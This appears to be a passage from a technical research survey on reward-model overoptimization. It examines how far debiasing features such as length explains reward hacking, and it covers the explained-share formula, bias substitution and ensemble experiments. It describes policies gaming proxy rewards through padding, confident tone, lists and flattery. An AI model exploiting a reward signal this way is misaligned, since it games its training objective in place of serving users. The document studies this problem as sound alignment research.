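When a policy still overoptimizes after debiasing, it is tempting to conclude that it has moved on to features nobody has named. Baldo and colleagues drew a conclusion of this kind from their retrained reward model, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues did so from length-controlled DPO. The reasoning amounts to an argument from leftovers:

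1. Debiasing removed the feature's influence on the reward for the responses the policy actually writes.
2. Debiasing changed nothing else that affects overoptimization, such as the reward model's accuracy, the scale of its scores or the strength of optimization.
3. The gold reward does not share the bias.
4. Gold reward still falls, so the fall has other causes.

### What the published cases measured

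The table compares the main debiasing methods on what this argument needs.

| Method | Feature targeted | Check on removal | Gold reward tracked as optimization increased? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, Singhal and colleagues | Length | Within-prompt correlation | No, finished policies only | Correlation of 0.62 on one of three datasets |
| ODIN, Chen and colleagues | Length | Pooled correlation | No, win score at each length | Much higher accuracy when the longer response won |
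| RRM, Liu and colleagues | Anything unrelated to the prompt | Planted phrase | Up to N = 64, still rising | Unknown, no decline reached |
| Crome, Srivastava and colleagues | Anything outside a list of good attributes | 23 kinds of rewording | Up to N = 32, against other reward models | Unknown, no decline reached |
| Counterfactual pairs, Kim and colleagues | Length | Accuracy when the shorter response won | No, finished policies only | Unknown |
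| Calibration, Huang and colleagues | Length | Pooled correlation | No, finished policies only | Within-prompt correlations, often larger than before |
| Direction removal, Fein and colleagues | Length, hedging, answer position | Accuracy on altered answers | No, N = 64 only | Most harmful flattery |
| Length term in DPO, Park and colleagues | Length | Length of outputs | Yes, in a later test | A rise and fall in win rate |
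| Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues | Flaws found during training | Judge model's verdicts | Yes | 13 to 39 per cent of the decline |

Only the last two methods have a published curve that shows gold reward declining. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases. True reward fell in at least one setting for five of them, including two declines found only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the methods. Twelve reported better policies but did not report whether other spurious features had changed. The other 13 did not measure how debiasing affected the quality of an optimized policy.

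### A formula for the explained share

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, as before. Let L₀(d) be the loss in gold reward with the ordinary reward model, meaning its highest value up to d minus its value at d. Let L_F(d) be the same loss after developers remove a set of features F. Then

explained share of F at d = 1 − L_F(d) / L₀(d).

A share of 1 means debiasing removed the decline, 0 means it left the decline as large as before, and a negative share means it made the decline worse. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence prevents a debiased policy from looking better only because it moved less from the initial policy.

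The share still depends on the KL divergence at which one measures it. Suppose, for example, that α = 1 in the best-of-N curve from Gao and colleagues, R = d(α − βd), and that debiasing lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4.

| d | Approximate N | Loss, ordinary reward model | Loss, debiased reward model | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 55% |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.00 | 1.23 | 39% |

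The debiased curve peaks later than the original, so just after the original curve's peak, debiasing seems to explain the whole loss. As d grows, the share it explains falls towards 20 per cent, the proportion by which debiasing reduced β.

No published case gives the numbers this formula needs. Dynalize's scores would give 61 to 87 per cent, but they are for policies trained for the same number of steps, whose KL divergences may differ. For length-controlled DPO, the decline appears only in a graph. Even with the numbers, the share would measure what the feature caused only if the argument's premises held.

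### Whether the feature was gone where the policy went

Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a feature as that feature's weight in the best linear approximation of the reward. The weight depends on the responses used to calculate it, so a correction can bring it to zero on test responses but leave it well above zero on the policy's responses. Suppose padding adds 0.002 points per token up to 300 tokens and 0.005 points per token beyond that. If all the test responses are under 300 tokens, subtracting 0.002 points per token makes the reward look unbiased, but the policy still gains 0.003 points for every token of padding past 300.

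A retest of ODIN suggests this premise can fail badly. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO on UltraFeedback and compared nine ways of supplying the reward. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on ODIN's quality head won 0 per cent of comparisons with its starting model. Its answers were the longest of the nine policies, at about four times the length of the starting model's. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model also won almost no comparisons, and its answers were a little over twice as long as the starting model's. The extra length may be a symptom of a general collapse, since a policy that no longer writes sensible text may also fail to end its answers. Either way, this run is not evidence of what a policy exploits once length is no longer rewarded.

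The premise failed more informatively in mathematics, where correctness can be checked. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used a *critic* as the reward. A critic is a network that PPO normally trains alongside the policy to predict the final reward from a partial response. This one had learned to predict whether an answer would be correct, but it also favored shorter responses. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, its score correlated with length at −0.43, and a policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning.

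To correct this, Li and colleagues sorted 512 of the starting policy's responses into ten length bands. They estimated how the score changed from band to band, treating correct and incorrect responses separately so that the correction would preserve the score difference between them. They then subtracted these estimates from the score, keeping them fixed during training. With this corrected score as the reward and no KL penalty, accuracy rose above that of a policy trained on real correctness labels before the gain disappeared.

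At least part of what remained here was again due to length. Li and colleagues report that the policy could exploit the remaining dependence on length, and that the strength of the correction determined whether responses grew or shrank. They solved this by converting the corrected score to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Once a response had passed the threshold, changing its length could not increase its reward further, and the policy matched the one trained on real labels.

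### Whether anything else changed

Debiasing usually changes the scale of the reward. In the KL-penalised objective, multiplying every score by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty coefficient τ by c. If removing length halves the spread of the scores, a policy trained with τ = 0.1 will optimise the remaining reward only as strongly as one trained with τ = 0.2 would have before. Its gold reward may then fall less because the policy moved less. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence reduces this problem, although two training runs can reach the same KL divergence through very different changes to the policy.

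Removing features can also change a reward model's accuracy. ODIN was less accurate than an ordinary reward model on WebGPT, while Crome was more accurate on RewardBench. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models and more data reduce overoptimization even when no feature is removed. Part of any improvement from Crome could therefore come from scoring correctness and safety more accurately, and a method that lowers accuracy could add to the remaining exploitation it is supposed to reveal.

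Fu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the size of a decline depends on more than the features a reward model favours. Their own method, called Preference as Reward, leaves the reward model alone and replaces each score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This never changes which of two responses scores higher, so every preference for length or flattery survives. It only makes further gains worth less once a score is high. The length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 70.8 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the same PPO procedure on unaltered scores.

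In that experiment, nearly all of the loss depended on how strongly training rewarded extreme scores. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards also destabilise PPO's critic. Consistent with this, the benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Some of the decline in other PPO experiments may therefore result from training failure, which no list of features would explain.

### Whether the gold reward shares the bias

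If the gold reward also favours length, it hides part of the damage from padding. Suppose padding lowers a policy's true win rate by 4 points and other exploitation lowers it by 6. Removing length then reduces the true loss from 10 points to 6, so length explains 40 per cent of it. But if the judge gave the longer answers a bonus worth 4 points, the measured loss would be 6 points both before and after length is removed, and length would seem to explain none of it. The GPT-4 judge in the DPO experiment may have had this effect.

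A gold reward can also share unidentified errors with the proxy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied *ensembles*, which combine the scores of several reward models. They evaluated the resulting policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more cases in which the win rate fell as KL divergence grew. An evaluator trained on the same labels as the proxy can therefore miss some overoptimization, both before and after debiasing.

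Most of this difficulty goes away when answers can be checked, so the mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues is valuable even though its correction failed. But length and tone matter most on tasks such as counselling and general advice, where answers cannot be checked this way.

### Exploitation that debiasing creates

The argument from leftovers treats the remaining decline as something that was there all along. Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can add to it. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. From the lowest penalty to the highest, the following changed:

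| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of free-form factual answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's levels when training did not include the penalty, so ordinary training against this reward model had not caused the harm.

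Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as bias substitution, with optimization moving from length to confidence. Some of the shift may have a simpler cause. Hedges and supporting facts take up tokens, so a policy trained to be brief would drop them and sound more certain even if the reward model did not reward confidence. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a reward model that does not reward confidence. Under either explanation, the length correction itself would have produced some of the exploitation that remains after it.

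Correlations between features suggest where such side effects might appear. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, but flattery did not change significantly in their GRPO runs.

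### Why the share depends on the order of removal

Suppose a policy can gain undeserved reward through length or through a confident tone, and that when one stops paying it relies more on the other. These invented losses are all at the same KL divergence:

| Features removed | Loss in gold reward |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Length | 9 |
| Confident tone | 8 |
| Both | 3 |

If developers remove length first, length explains 10 per cent of the original loss, and removing the confident tone afterwards explains another 60 per cent. If they remove tone first, tone explains 20 per cent and length another 50 per cent. The total is 70 per cent either way, but each feature's share depends on the order of removal. A developer who removed only length would see 90 per cent of the loss remain and badly underestimate how much named features can explain.

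Features can also interact in the opposite way. If long answers do harm mainly when they are also confident, removing either feature alone might cut the loss from 10 to 4, and removing both might cut it to 3. The feature removed first then explains 60 per cent of the loss, and the other adds 10 percentage points. Adding the shares from separate experiments would give 120 per cent.

Averaging over all orders gives each feature a single number, which game theorists call its Shapley value. In the table's example, length gets 30 per cent and tone gets 40. These values sum to the share that the features explain together, but a developer can't use them to predict what happens when only one feature is removed. They also require a lot of compute, because ten features have 1,024 combinations, and each would need its own debiased reward and a policy optimized against it.

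### Rewards built only from named features

Another approach starts with named features and examines how much exploitation they allow. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 properties, such as factuality, readability and being too long. They added response length as a fourteenth feature and used logistic regression on preference pairs to set the weights. The reward was the weighted sum of these features.

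Go and colleagues then repeated the gold-reward design from Gao and colleagues, using existing reward models as the gold reward and best-of-N with N up to 256. The gap between proxy and gold scores grew with N for every proxy, but it grew less when the proxy used only named features. Across the values of N, the rank correlation between average proxy and average gold scores was about 0.93 on both datasets for the named-feature reward. For an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, Flan-T5, it was 0.67 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other.

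Unnamed features could still contribute to the remaining gap, even though every input to this reward has a name. The language model that rates factuality can make mistakes, and a response may earn a high rating by merely sounding factual. The measurement of a named feature can therefore contain unnamed errors, and it may not stay accurate under optimization.

Breaking quality into parts also contributed little to the advantage over the ordinary reward model, most of which came from asking a general language model for a rating at all. With another language model, Claude 2, as judge, the best of 16 responses beat the starting model's in 74.2 per cent of comparisons when chosen with the full set of features, 70.7 per cent when chosen with a single rating for helpfulness, and 58.8 per cent when chosen by the ordinary reward model. The gold reward for one of the two datasets was an OpenAssistant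 model built on DeBERTa, probably the one that Fein and colleagues later found to favour verbose answers, so its scores may have hidden some exploitation of length.

### Errors that reward models share

Ensembles can also be used to divide exploitation into errors particular to one reward model and errors common to all. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5 language models with five random seeds and turned each into five reward models. Ensembles that combined reward models from different pretraining seeds worked best. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N with such an ensemble won 90 per cent of comparisons with the starting policy, while a single reward model won 85.3 per cent on average. Ensembling therefore removes some errors without anyone having to name the features behind them.

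Much of the reward exploitation that survived the ensembles involved features that can be named. Eisenstein and colleagues looked through the outputs of policies trained against the ensembles and identified five changes. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. When training rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. In a test of helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 to about 50 per cent. This increase appeared with three of the five individual reward models and also with the ensemble that averaged all five, so an error can survive averaging even when some of the models don't share it.

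This is good evidence that named shortcuts account for part of the errors reward models share. It can't establish how large a part, because Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes they could describe and count, and would have missed any they couldn't.

At the other extreme, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 can score meaningless text higher than GPT-5's answers, although it scores random text low. No feature a reader would name explains those scores. However, a policy that a KL penalty keeps close to ordinary language is very unlikely to write such text, so the finding shows that reward models can make large errors that named features don't explain, but not that policies usually exploit those errors.

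### Why predicting labels is a different question

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report a share for named features, but it concerns predicting human preferences rather than reward exploitation. They analysed seven preference datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses. The autoencoder produced 32 features, about four of which were active for any one pair, and a language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". They then used logistic regression on these features to predict which response people preferred.

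The features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This does not establish that named features cause two thirds of reward exploitation.

Many of the features are not spurious. In votes from Chatbot Arena, with length held constant, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. Refusing a reasonable request makes a response worse, so a reward model that penalizes such refusals is working properly. The other third of the improvement may reflect aspects of quality that short descriptions miss, so it is not necessarily error.

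A policy can also overuse a feature that barely predicts the preference labels. In the helpfulness data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so list format would have barely predicted which response won, yet lists spread to half of the policy's outputs. More generally, if a phrase distinguishes the responses in only 1 per cent of pairs, learning it can raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point over guessing, but a policy can add the phrase to every response it writes.

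Reward models that predict labels equally well can also produce different policies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task at each model size, and those 25 had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pairs. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different best responses from the same 16 more than half of the time. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no relationship in their DPO experiments between how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences and how often the policy's outputs won.

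### An experiment that could measure the share

As of October 2026, there is no known gold-reward simulation that removes a named shortcut from the proxy. The experiment by Go and colleagues comes close, but it replaces the whole reward model instead of removing one feature from it.

Such a simulation could plant a bias of known size. A gold model would score pairs of responses, as in the design by Gao and colleagues, and a second set of labels would add a fixed bonus per token to those scores before choosing the winner. Researchers would then train three proxies on the same pairs:

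- a *clean* proxy, on labels without the bonus;
- a *biased* proxy, on labels with the bonus;
- a *debiased* proxy, on labels with the bonus and with a correction such as ODIN or calibration.

They would optimize policies against each proxy over a wide range of KL divergences, with several runs at each setting, and measure quality with the original gold score. The decline under the clean proxy is what would remain if removal were perfect. It is unlikely to be zero, since Aouad and colleagues showed that limited data alone can cap what optimization achieves. If the losses at some KL divergence were 10 for the biased proxy, 4 for the clean one and 6 for the debiased one, the planted bonus would explain 60 per cent of the loss, but the usual comparison before and after debiasing would give 40 per cent. The 20-point difference would come from length bias that the correction failed to remove,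 or from damage that the correction caused.

Several additions would test the premises directly. One is to rescale each proxy's scores to match the gold model's degree of preference on held-out pairs, as Gao and colleagues did, so that differences in scale are not mistaken for differences in bias. Measuring the within-prompt correlation between length and reward on the policy's own responses throughout training would show whether longer responses had stopped receiving higher scores. Tracking confidence and flattery at the same points would reveal bias substitution. A control that removes an arbitrary direction from the network would show how much the decline changes when developers disturb a reward model without removing any bias.

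The result would apply to the planted bonus and the gold model. Extending it to human preferences would require knowing how much raters overvalue length, and Ferrara and colleagues proved that this can't be determined from preference votes alone. But the result would still show which debiasing methods recover a known share and how far the others miss it. Planting a second bias, for confident tone, and training clean proxies for all four combinations would also measure how strongly the two features interact.
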